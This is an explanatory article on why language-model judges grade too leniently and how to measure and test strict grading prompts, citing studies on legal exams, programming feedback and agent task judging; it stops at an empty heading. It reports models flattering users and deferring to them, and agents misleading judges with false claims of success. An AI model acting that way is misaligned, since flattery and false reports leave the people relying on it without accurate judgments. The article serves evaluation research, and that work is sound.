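# Prompting a language model to grade strictly: strict roles, blinding and their limits

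## What a model judge is and why it may grade too kindly

A large language model acts as a judge when someone asks it to grade, compare or accept answers, usually ones written by another language model. Developers use judges to rank models, filter training data and check the work of automated agents, because human raters are slow and expensive. Judges often accept answers they should reject. This is usually called leniency, which means scoring answers more favourably than human raters do, or than the facts justify.

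A clear example comes from Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts and selects its members partly through a written test in which candidates draft a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam. The official committee and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each graded the same papers out of 100. GPT-4o used scoring criteria taken from the committee's own documents.

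| Model that wrote the paper | Committee | GPT-4o as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 51 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Bielik 11B (a Polish open model) | 8 | 85 | 77 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three papers, while GPT-4o's scores would have passed them all. GPT-4o inflated the worst paper's score the most, so subtracting a fixed amount, such as 50 points, from every score would not correct the grades. Its scores spanned only five points, compared with the committee's 29, and it ranked Claude's paper above GPT-4.1's, which the committee did not. Of the eight grading criteria, the use of legal provisions showed the widest gap. The committee gave every paper zero out of 30 on it because the papers invented some articles and misapplied real ones, while GPT-4o gave every paper 28.

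GPT-4o gave these high scores even though its prompt contained a list of the correct findings and an instruction to grade with "the critical eye of a senior judge". Karp and colleagues did not run the judge without this strict role, so the role may have lowered the scores a little or not at all. The sample was also small, with three papers and one judge. The committee knew that AI had written the papers, because legal constraints ruled out blind marking. Its members maintained that this made no difference because the papers were so far below the human ones. Prejudice might explain a few lost points, but it could hardly explain a gap of 77 points.

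### Forms of grading

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number or a verdict such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Leniency matters mainly for single-answer scoring, because a judge that is equally lenient toward both answers in a pair must still choose one. Pairwise results therefore depend on discrimination, meaning how well the judge tells good answers from bad ones. Single-answer scoring also depends on a threshold, meaning how good an answer must look before the judge accepts it. A judge with a very low threshold can rank every answer correctly and still accept them all. GPT-4o had trouble with both discrimination and its threshold in the Polish exam.

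A judge may be given the correct answer (reference-based grading) or have to rely on its own knowledge (reference-free grading). A reference makes grading much easier but does not remove leniency. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges trivia questions, the accepted answers and the answers of nine models, and asked for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Human raters agreed with their majority verdict about 98.5% of the time, so there was little room for honest disagreement.

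To estimate leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge returns the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability $P_+$. An unbiased judge would have a $P_+$ of 0.5. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. JudgeLM 7B, a small model built for judging, leaned the other way at 0.19. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are dated, but they show that a judge can lean towards acceptance even when it is given the right answer.

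### The assistant and the judge

A chat model receives its input in labelled parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, the user turn holds what a person types, and the assistant turn holds the model's reply. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a test set-up typical of ordinary chat. The system prompt begins "You are a helpful assistant", a user turn asks a question, and after the model answers, a second user turn disputes the answer.

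A judge prompt fills the same slots. It often opens by calling the model an impartial judge, tells it to assess the answer below for accuracy and completeness, and asks for a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 10. The question and the answer follow, often in the user turn, and the model gives its verdict in the assistant turn. Some judge prompts assign no character. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a prompt for translations that asks only for a quality score within a given range, based on fluency and adequacy, with no explanation.

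In either case, only the text changes. The same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) produce both the verdict on a legal paper and the cheerful reply to a request for holiday tips.

Training sets those weights in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example instructions paired with good replies. Preference training shows it pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts it towards the preferred kind. The stages after pre-training are called post-training, and they give a chat model its default character, the helpful-assistant persona, which is agreeable, supportive and eager to be useful. Most advice on strict prompts comes from the worry that this persona persists when the model acts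 as a judge, so that it stays supportive of an answer it should fail.

### Three possible sources of leniency

A model judge may grade too kindly because training has given it a habit of agreeing, because it fails to notice an error in the answer, or because cues in the prompt favour the answer.

A model with a trained habit of agreeing accepts a wrong answer even though it could recognize the error. Its threshold for accepting answers is too low, and an instruction to be strict might raise it.

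A judge may also pass a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to notice the error, and a change of tone does not fix that. Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified. In their example of an under-specified answer, the question asks for five Tudor monarchs and the answer gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without the numerals. The judge may have missed the omission or applied a looser standard than the human raters, and we can't tell which from the figures. In the Polish case, GPT-4o seems more likely to have missed the errors. It had a list of correct findings, but it would have needed to know the statutes to spot an invented article elsewhere in a paper.

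Cues in a prompt can bias a judge that is otherwise competent and fair. Prompts often include a few worked examples of grading, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of those examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus on two sets of questions about videos. An equal skew towards rejection did not push the rate below the consensus. This suggests that it may be hard to make a judge strict through prompting, although a more extreme skew towards rejection remains untested.

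Features of the answer itself can also sway a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of the method, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described judges favouring longer answers even when these were no clearer or more accurate. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still found severe biases in most of the judges it tested, including strong newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

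### Does helpfulness training cause it?

Most of the relevant research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy that it showed after preference training, the stage commonly blamed because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

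Post-training as a whole still mattered, but its effect varied by test. Scores for social flattery, such as validating people who ask for advice, rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. When a user argued against a correct answer, however, the base models gave way more often than the fine-tuned ones.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for such mixed results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave 13 model versions multiple-choice questions with and without an inserted claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved the odds. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. Every post-trained model also showed a tendency to drop an answer when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative,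 which was largely absent from base models.

An answer submitted for grading is more like a claim in the prompt than an objection raised mid-conversation. If models treat it like such a claim, some of their leniency comes from pre-training and would appear even in a model that nobody had trained to be helpful, though neither study tested grading.

Two studies compared base and post-trained models as judges. In one, Sato and colleagues had four small models score translations from 0 to 9. The base models' scores varied widely, but after post-training the scores clustered around 8, largely regardless of translation quality, which looks much like the Polish result. Even so, the correlation with human scores was higher after post-training in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair, and all four exceptions came from one model, Gemma. The researchers measured how tightly the scores clustered,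 not how far they were above human averages, so this is only suggestive evidence of leniency.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested six larger model families as fact-checkers on political claims with known truth values. They measured how much more readily each model labelled false claims as false than it did true claims. This gap widened after post-training in every family. The smallest increase was from 0.70 to 1.11 on their scale, and the largest was from 0.70 to 2.34. Even if post-training makes judges more lenient, it also makes them considerably better at telling false claims from true ones.

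*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a built-in problem with comparisons of this kind. Post-training is what enables a text predictor to follow grading instructions, so the difference between a base judge and its post-trained version combines the effect of that ability with the effects of everything else the training taught, and the comparison cannot separate them.

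A cleaner test would train a working judge to agree with people and count how many more bad answers it then accepts. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They showed a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and asked it whether the answer was right. Before any further training, the model called 47.4% of wrong answers correct (its false-positive rate). Models of this size can add one-digit numbers, so a habit of agreeing looks like a better explanation than ignorance.

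The researchers then trained the model with a reward that partly favored agreement, and the rate moved only slightly, to 47.9%. Accepting a wrong sum earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and rejecting it earned 1. If the rewards were spread evenly over that range, agreeing earned no more on average than honesty, so the model had little reason to become more agreeable. The result therefore doesn't show that training a model to agree leaves its grading unchanged.

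The rate fell to 21.6% when Harris and colleagues labelled each training prompt with how suggestible the evaluator was, then tested the model with a label describing a strict evaluator. But the old behaviour persisted in three of nine training runs. In models not trained this way, the strict label changed little.

There is also evidence that models have no general habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, and found that they leaned towards "no" when answering in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Current assistants also differ widely in how far they go along with users. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated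 confidence in a claim shifts with the user's apparent view. In conversation, scores ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are post-trained assistants, so helpfulness training does not by itself determine how much a model defers. Every model tested became much more compliant when the prompt was an instruction rather than conversation. Grading prompts are also instructions, although the study did not test grading.

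The claim that helpfulness training causes lenient grading is therefore mostly an assumption. Post-training increases some kinds of flattery in chat, and in small models it pushes scores into a narrow band near the top of the scale. But none of these experiments shows that post-training makes a judge accept more bad answers.

People can try to improve a model judge by changing its prompt, even before they know why it is lenient. Four changes are easy to test on any model: giving the judge a strict role, hiding who wrote the answer, hiding who endorses it, and grading in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains only the grading task and the answer. The strict role is meant to counter the habit of agreeing. Hiding the author and the endorser removes cues that could sway the grade, and a fresh context removes the earlier conversation, where post-trained models are most likely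 to give in. None of these changes adds to the judge's knowledge of the subject, so they probably won't reduce any leniency that comes from missed errors.

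## Measuring leniency before changing the prompt

We can tell whether a new prompt makes a judge stricter only if we know how lenient the judge was under the old one. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of leniency when bad answers are rare. If 900 of 1,000 answers are good, a judge that accepts all 1,000 without reading them is right 90% of the time.

Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. A lenient judge has a high TPR and a low TNR, however many bad answers the batch contains.

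Choosing a judge by accuracy can mean choosing the wrong one. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%) because harmless responses were so common. The researchers recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught (TPR) and the share of harmless responses passed (TNR). The first judge scored higher on this measure. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

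### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both rates. They took 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students and had 14 language models write comments to help the students fix them. The same 14 models then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, marking 5,520 valid and 453 invalid.

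Most judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, so they let through more than three-quarters of the invalid comments. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a TPR of 83.8% and a TNR of 53.5%, so it caught far more invalid comments than the others but also rejected far more valid ones. Only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid, so a judge could miss most of them and still have an accuracy above 90%.

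The prompt encouraged care by telling the judge to find the student's mistakes first, then compare the program with a corrected version, and only then classify each comment. It also warned that the comments might be invalid. But it attributed them to a teaching assistant, and the first comment in its worked example was valid. Either detail could have made the judges more likely to accept comments, but the researchers did not test this.

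The judges also tended to miss the same errors. Only 2% of the invalid comments were caught by all 14 judges, and more than a quarter were caught by none. Some of those errors were probably too hard for the models to detect. Jain and colleagues tried to correct the results afterwards, with a veto by a minority of judges and with a regression on human labels.

### What a pass rate conceals

Developers often report only the share of answers that a judge accepts. Jain and colleagues give a formula for it:

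$$\text{share judged valid} = g \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-g)(1-\text{TNR})$$

Here $g$ is the true share of valid answers. The first term covers valid answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers invalid ones that it accepts.

The table applies the formula to 900 good and 100 bad answers. The lenient judge is hypothetical, and most of the 14 judges exceeded one of its two rates and fell short of the other. The second judge has Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured rates.

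| | Lenient judge (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (TPR 83.8%, TNR 53.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 939 | about 801 |
| Bad answers caught | 25 | about 54 |
| Good answers rejected | 36 | about 146 |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 80.8% |

The lenient judge is more accurate, even though it accepts three-quarters of the bad answers. Accepting every answer would be 90% accurate, which is better than either judge.

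A low pass rate does not prove that a judge catches errors, since the judge may be rejecting good answers. The true share of good answers is 90%. The lenient judge passes 93.9% of all answers, which is slightly too many, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passes 80.1%, which is far too few. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepts nearly half of the bad answers.

The direction of the error also depends on the batch. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates quality whenever the true share of good answers is below

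$$\frac{1-\text{TNR}}{(1-\text{TNR})+(1-\text{TPR})}$$

and understates it above that point. The crossover is about 95% for the lenient judge and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If only half of the answers were good, both judges would overstate the share, at 85.5% and about 65%.

Leniency also makes it harder to compare the models that wrote the answers. Collot and colleagues show that the gap a judge measures between two models is the true gap times TPR + TNR − 1, if the judge's rates are the same for both. That factor is 0.21 for the lenient judge and 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one model were ten percentage points better than another, the lenient judge would report a gap of about two points, which noise could easily hide.

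### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Replacing the lenient judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 29 more bad answers and reject about 110 more good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro might be better at discriminating between good and bad answers, or it might only have a higher threshold for accepting an answer. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two separately.

The theory treats the judge as if it gave every answer an internal quality score and accepted those above a cutoff. The scores of good answers form one bell curve, and the scores of bad answers form another, centred lower. In the simplest version, both curves have the same width. Discrimination is then the distance between their centres, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), and the threshold is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them, written $c$:

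$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(1-\text{TNR})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(1-\text{TNR})\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.96)$ is about 1.75. A $d'$ of 0 means the judge cannot tell good answers from bad. A negative $c$ means the cutoff is on the lenient side of the midpoint, and a positive $c$ means it is on the strict side.

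For the lenient judge, $z(0.96)$ is 1.75 and $z(0.75)$ is 0.67, so $d'$ is 1.08 and $c$ is −1.21. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, $z(0.838)$ is 0.99 and $z(0.465)$ is −0.09, so $d'$ is 1.07 and $c$ is −0.45. By this measure, the two judges are about equally good at telling good answers from bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a stricter threshold for accepting an answer, but its negative $c$ means it still leans towards leniency.

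A prompt that only raised the threshold could make the lenient judge grade much like Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 10% of the answers were bad, that change would reject almost four more good answers for every extra bad one it caught. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer did about four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If half of the answers were bad, the same change would reject fewer than one more good answer for every two extra bad ones it caught.

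Balanced accuracy depends on both leniency and skill. The lenient judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same $d'$, but their balanced accuracies are 60.5% and 68.7%, which could be mistaken for a difference in skill. Moving a very low threshold towards the midpoint raises balanced accuracy even when the judge gets no better at telling answers apart.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) used these measures on judges that erred in the opposite direction. They gave five judges 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria. The recommendation was either right or broke exactly one criterion, and the judge always saw a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work.

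When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, a detailed account of the checking lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. The judges' threshold for accepting a recommendation rose, but their ability to tell good recommendations from bad did not fall ($d'$ was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it). They rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations either way, while the share of good ones they rejected grew from 39% to 60%. On the scale used here, $c$ rose from 0.94 to 1.59. (The published values are negative because Chen and colleagues count a rejection as the positive outcome.) The effect came mainly from three open-weight models, and two Claude Opus models barely changed.

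The comparison between the lenient judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the assumption that the two curves are equally wide. If the scores of bad answers were spread one and a half times as widely as those of good answers, the same TPR and TNR would put the centres 0.74 apart for the lenient judge and 1.12 apart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, measured in standard deviations of the good answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be clearly better at telling good answers from bad ones.

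A single pair of rates isn't enough to tell which version is right. If the judge returns scores, the developer can get more evidence by calculating TPR and TNR at several pass marks and seeing how they change together. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted models with unequal widths to results from three language models over 168,000 trials of factual questions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both discrimination and the threshold. A change to the prompt might do the same, so it is safer to measure both than to assume that a stricter tone affects only the threshold.

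### Why one measurement is not enough

The figures from programming feedback do not apply to all judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 newer and older models could judge whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Human annotators labelled 1,019 runs, of which 57% were failures. Each judge saw the agent's actions, stated reasoning and last five screenshots.

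The best judges were far more balanced than those that Jain and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. Some models were slightly too strict, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 80.9% of the successes and rejected 87.2% of the failures. The small open model Qwen3-VL-30B was very lenient, accepting 99.8% of the successes but rejecting only 46.3% of the failures.

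Most mistakes were still lenient. Accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors, and wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. This is partly because more runs failed than succeeded, but that alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.3 to one if the judge had equal error rates on both. The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account, so a false claim of success could easily mislead them. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the choice of screenshots altered only 5–7%.

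Newer models don't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because GPT-4o was a judge in both. It rejected 69.0% of the failed runs, whereas no judge of programming feedback, including GPT-4o, had a TNR above 53.5%. On a subset of 284 especially hard runs, GPT-4o's TNR dropped to 17.2%. A judge's TNR thus depends on the kind of answer it grades, and a lenient judge can seem careful if the test set is easy.

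On this hard subset, accuracy can also hide excessive strictness. About 70% of its runs were failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched the best model's accuracy of 69.7%.

The ranking of judges from lenient to strict can change with the task. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another's answers on two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, but among the harshest on MindEval, which simulates mental-health support sessions. On MindEval, it gave answers from Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 1.69 out of 5, while the panel of five judges averaged 2.48. The study measured severity against the panel's average and had no human scores, so a judge that looked harsh may have been right. Still, the change in ranking is enough reason not to assume that a judge that is strict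 on one task will be strict on another.

A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two small models' answers to biology questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The judge was especially poor at rejecting Gemma 3's wrong answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, yet the raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. The judge's results for the two models were much more even on mathematics questions.

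### Building the test

A useful test starts with answers known to be good or bad. Human experts can label real answers, as in the studies of programming feedback and computer use, but this is slow. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on their 1,019 runs. Planting errors in good answers takes less work, and the tester knows exactly what is wrong. But planted errors may be too easy to catch. The judges in the restaurant study caught almost all of them, so TNR was already too high to show an improvement.

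The bad answers should therefore resemble those the judge will grade in use and come from the same models. It also helps to record the type of each error, because a single TNR averages the errors a judge nearly always catches with those it mostly misses, such as the under-specified answers in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test.

The next step is to run the current prompt on the whole set and record TPR and TNR. Some replies will not contain a usable verdict. Jain and colleagues initially lost 9.7% of their replies this way, mostly because fields were missing or mismatched. The tester should decide in advance how to treat these replies and report their number, because a new prompt may change that too.

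Then the tester changes one element of the prompt and runs the same answers again. If a new prompt adds a strict role, hides the author's name and asks for a written explanation, an increase in TNR could come from any of the three. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored one another's answers to 420 questions with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The models then repeated the scoring twice, once with the names visible and once with the order fixed, so each repeat changed only one thing from the first version. In the fixed order, however, each position always held the same model's answer, so the effect of position could not be separated from the effect of the model.

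Everything outside the prompt should stay the same, including the model version and the temperature. Even then, some verdicts will change by chance. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7, between 6% and 9% of its verdicts changed. Running the old prompt twice shows how large this variation is. Repeated runs make each verdict more reliable, but judging 50 bad answers three times still tests the judge on only 50 bad answers.

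### How many answers it takes

The number of bad answers usually limits what a test can detect. Suppose that the current TNR is 25% and the tester wants to notice a rise to 40%. With the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power) requires about 150 bad answers for each prompt, if the two samples are independent:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.25 \cdot 0.75 + 0.40 \cdot 0.60)}{(0.40-0.25)^2} \approx 150$$

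If only 7.5% of answers are bad, as in the programming study, finding 150 bad ones means labelling about 2,000 answers. This is a good reason to collect bad answers deliberately instead of taking a random sample.

Testing both prompts on the same answers reduces the number needed further, because only answers whose verdict changes show a difference between the prompts. If the new prompt changed 15% of the bad answers from accepted to rejected and none from rejected to accepted, about 50 bad answers would be enough. If it changed 20% to rejected and 5% to accepted, the test would need about 85. The analysis must pair each answer's two verdicts, for example with McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction.

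A stricter prompt can also do harm by rejecting good answers. If TPR fell from 96% to 90%, the grader would reject 54 more out of 900 good answers. Detecting that drop with the same power takes about 280 good answers per prompt if the prompts are tested on independent samples.

A test of this size measures threshold more precisely than discrimination. With 150 bad and 280 good answers, the lenient judge's $c$ of −1.21 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.17, and its $d'$ of 1.08 an interval of about ±0.34. A shift to Gemini 2.5 Pro's threshold would be clear, but the test could miss a modest gain in $d'$. A result of "no significant change" in $d'$ would therefore not mean that discrimination had stayed the same.

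Very large tests have the opposite problem: they can make trivial changes statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias in judges and reports that almost all of them would have counted as showing a bias on significance alone, so it also required a minimum effect size. For the median language-model judge from 2026, six of the twelve tests showed a bias when the minimum was 2 changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, but only three did when it was 10. Testers should likewise decide beforehand how large a gain in TNR they need and how much TPR they are willing to lose for it.

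Anyone who tries many prompts and keeps the best one should check it on labelled answers that were not used to choose it. With 20 prompts and 85 bad answers, one prompt will probably look better than the rest by luck.

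## Writing a strict role and testing what it changes

The simplest way to make a judge stricter is to tell it to be harsh. Overton tried this in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a short test from the University of Idaho, after a judge had given nearly everything high marks. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It rated explanations that four models, including itself, had written for a sentiment-analysis task, which involves deciding whether a text is positive, neutral or negative. Overton sampled 400 texts and had the judge rate the explanations on nine criteria, such as fluency, coherence and factuality, each on a five-step scale.

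Overton then added three lines to the prompt. The new opening told the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". A line in the middle reminded it to respond as a harsh critic, and a line near the end told it to check that it had been harsh and to change its response if necessary.

Average scores fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations, and the scores spread more widely over the scale. The largest drop was in coherence for GPT-OSS's own explanations, from 4.86 to 3.63. On the other eight criteria, its explanations lost 0.13 points on average, about the same as the 0.12 or 0.13 lost by the other models' explanations. If GPT-OSS overreacts to the harsh prompt when it judges itself, as Overton suggested, it does so only on coherence. Relevance scores stayed at 5.00 or just below for every model, so the harsh lines had no effect there.

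Overton had no human labels, so the test can't show that the lower scores were more accurate. With the wider spread, GPT-OSS ranked last of the four models, behind Gemma 3, which Overton had included because it did poorly on the sentiment task. A model can classify badly and still explain itself well, so this ranking is only weak evidence against treating more spread as better judgment. The original prompt already told the judge that its evaluations "should be very critical", so the test compared a critical judge with a harsher one. A strict role might have a larger effect on a prompt without that instruction.

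### Character and rules

Overton's three lines mostly describe a character. They don't define a fault or specify how to handle a doubtful answer. Many strict prompts add operative rules, which set the score for a particular situation.

Two studies published both strict and lenient versions of their prompts. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested six roles on small models that marked answers right or wrong. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested strict and lenient roles on essays and news summaries. An unrelated study of programming feedback has the same main title.

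| Prompt | Character | Operative rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overton, harsh | Extremely harsh but fair evaluator | Check the response for harshness before finishing |
| Laddha and colleagues, strict | Highly critical academic reviewer | Penalize vagueness, missing steps and wrong terminology; "If uncertain, lower the score" |
| Laddha and colleagues, lenient | Supportive teacher | Give partial credit; go easy on minor errors |
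| Song and colleagues, strict (essays) | Very strict, conservative evaluator | Assume the essay has flaws; give 3 or less without specific evidence of quality |
| Song and colleagues, lenient (essays) | Evaluator who recognizes potential | Give 3 or more unless there is an obvious flaw; do not invent strengths |

A character leaves the model to work out what harshness means for the task. A rule is easier to check, because a tester can see from the verdicts whether the judge followed it. Neither Laddha and colleagues nor Song and colleagues added the character and the rules separately, so we can't tell from their results which part of a strict role matters.

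Rules about what to do when unsure need particular care because they change how readily a judge rejects answers without making it better at telling good answers from bad. Suppose a judge is unsure about 100 answers, of which 30 are bad. Rejecting them all loses 70 good answers, while accepting them all lets 30 bad ones through. Rejecting is the better policy here only if a wrong acceptance does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

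*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that writes machine-learning papers and then reviews them. Its public code includes one version of the reviewer's instructions that favours rejection in uncertain cases and another that favours acceptance. A developer who switches versions changes the outcome for exactly those papers where the reviewer has the least evidence for a decision.

Some prompts instead place the burden of proof on the criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three models reviewed 82 research papers under a prompt that told them to avoid speculation when uncertain and warned that experts would check their claims. They could list at most five significant problems, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to list none. The harsh version of Overton's prompt kept a milder safeguard, an instruction not to "find fault where there is none".

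### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Laddha and colleagues used reference-based grading. They gave each judge a question, the correct answer and a solution from one of two "student" models, and asked whether the solution was correct. The questions came from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Five judges played each of the six roles, which the researchers put in a system message before the grading task.

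Each judge's output was limited to either 10 tokens (words or parts of words), which allowed only a one-word verdict, or 8,192 tokens, which left room to reason step by step first. Each combination of judge, role and output limit covered 64,824 judgments, so the standard error was only about 0.12 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Response | No role | Strict | Lenient |
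|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | Short | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 |
| | Long | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | Short | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 |
| | Long | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 |
| | Long | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Short | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 |
| | Long | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Short | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
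| | Long | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 |

The strict role raised accuracy in three of the ten settings. The biggest gain was 1.46 points, for Qwen3-4B with short verdicts, but that judge gained more from the lenient role (2.15 points). It also improved under the other four roles, which told it to be an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor or a judge of helpfulness. Strictness therefore probably doesn't explain its gain, and perhaps any system message would have helped.

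Roles made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B's accuracy when it gave short verdicts. Its accuracy with the six roles ranged from 89.32% to 89.40%, all slightly below its accuracy with no role.

A role could lower a weaker judge's accuracy by more than 10 points. The lenient role cut LLaMA-3.1-8B from 86.79% to 76.59% with short verdicts. Averaged over the benchmarks, about 73% of the student solutions were right, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well. Laddha and colleagues suggest that LLaMA had begun to grade whether the attempt was reasonable instead of whether the answer was right. The strict role cut Phi-4-mini from 87.61% to 75.70% with long reasoning, which they attribute to the judge second-guessing correct answers. Both explanations are plausible, but accuracy alone can't confirm them; a fall in TNR for LLaMA and in TPR for Phi-4-mini would do so.

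The set-up left little for a role to influence. Each judge had the correct answer, and the task prompt told it to look only at the student's final answer. If the reference is 42 and the student wrote 42, even a strict judge has little room to be harsh. A strict role might help or hurt more when the judge has no reference.

### Why longer reasoning can enlarge the effect

Phi-4-mini lost 1.36 points under the strict role with short verdicts and 11.91 points with long ones. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the role can influence the judge further with each extra token of reasoning.

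A conflict between the instructions may also have contributed. The strict role required the judge to penalize missing steps and vagueness, while the task prompt required it to ignore the student's reasoning. A judge limited to one word can do little more than compare two final answers, but one allowed to write more can list objections to the student's working and then reject a correct answer because of them. If the conflict did contribute, the remedy is to make the role and the grading task agree on what counts as a fault.

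Longer reasoning widened the gap between the best and worst role for some judges and narrowed it for others. The gap grew from 1.06 to 11.74 points for Phi-4-mini, from 0.55 to 1.36 for Phi-4 and from 0.08 to 0.49 for Qwen3-14B. It shrank from 10.49 to 6.15 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 1.39 to 0.30 for Qwen3-4B. Developers therefore need to retest a role that is harmless with short verdicts if they later let the judge reason at length.

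### Detailed rules on newer models

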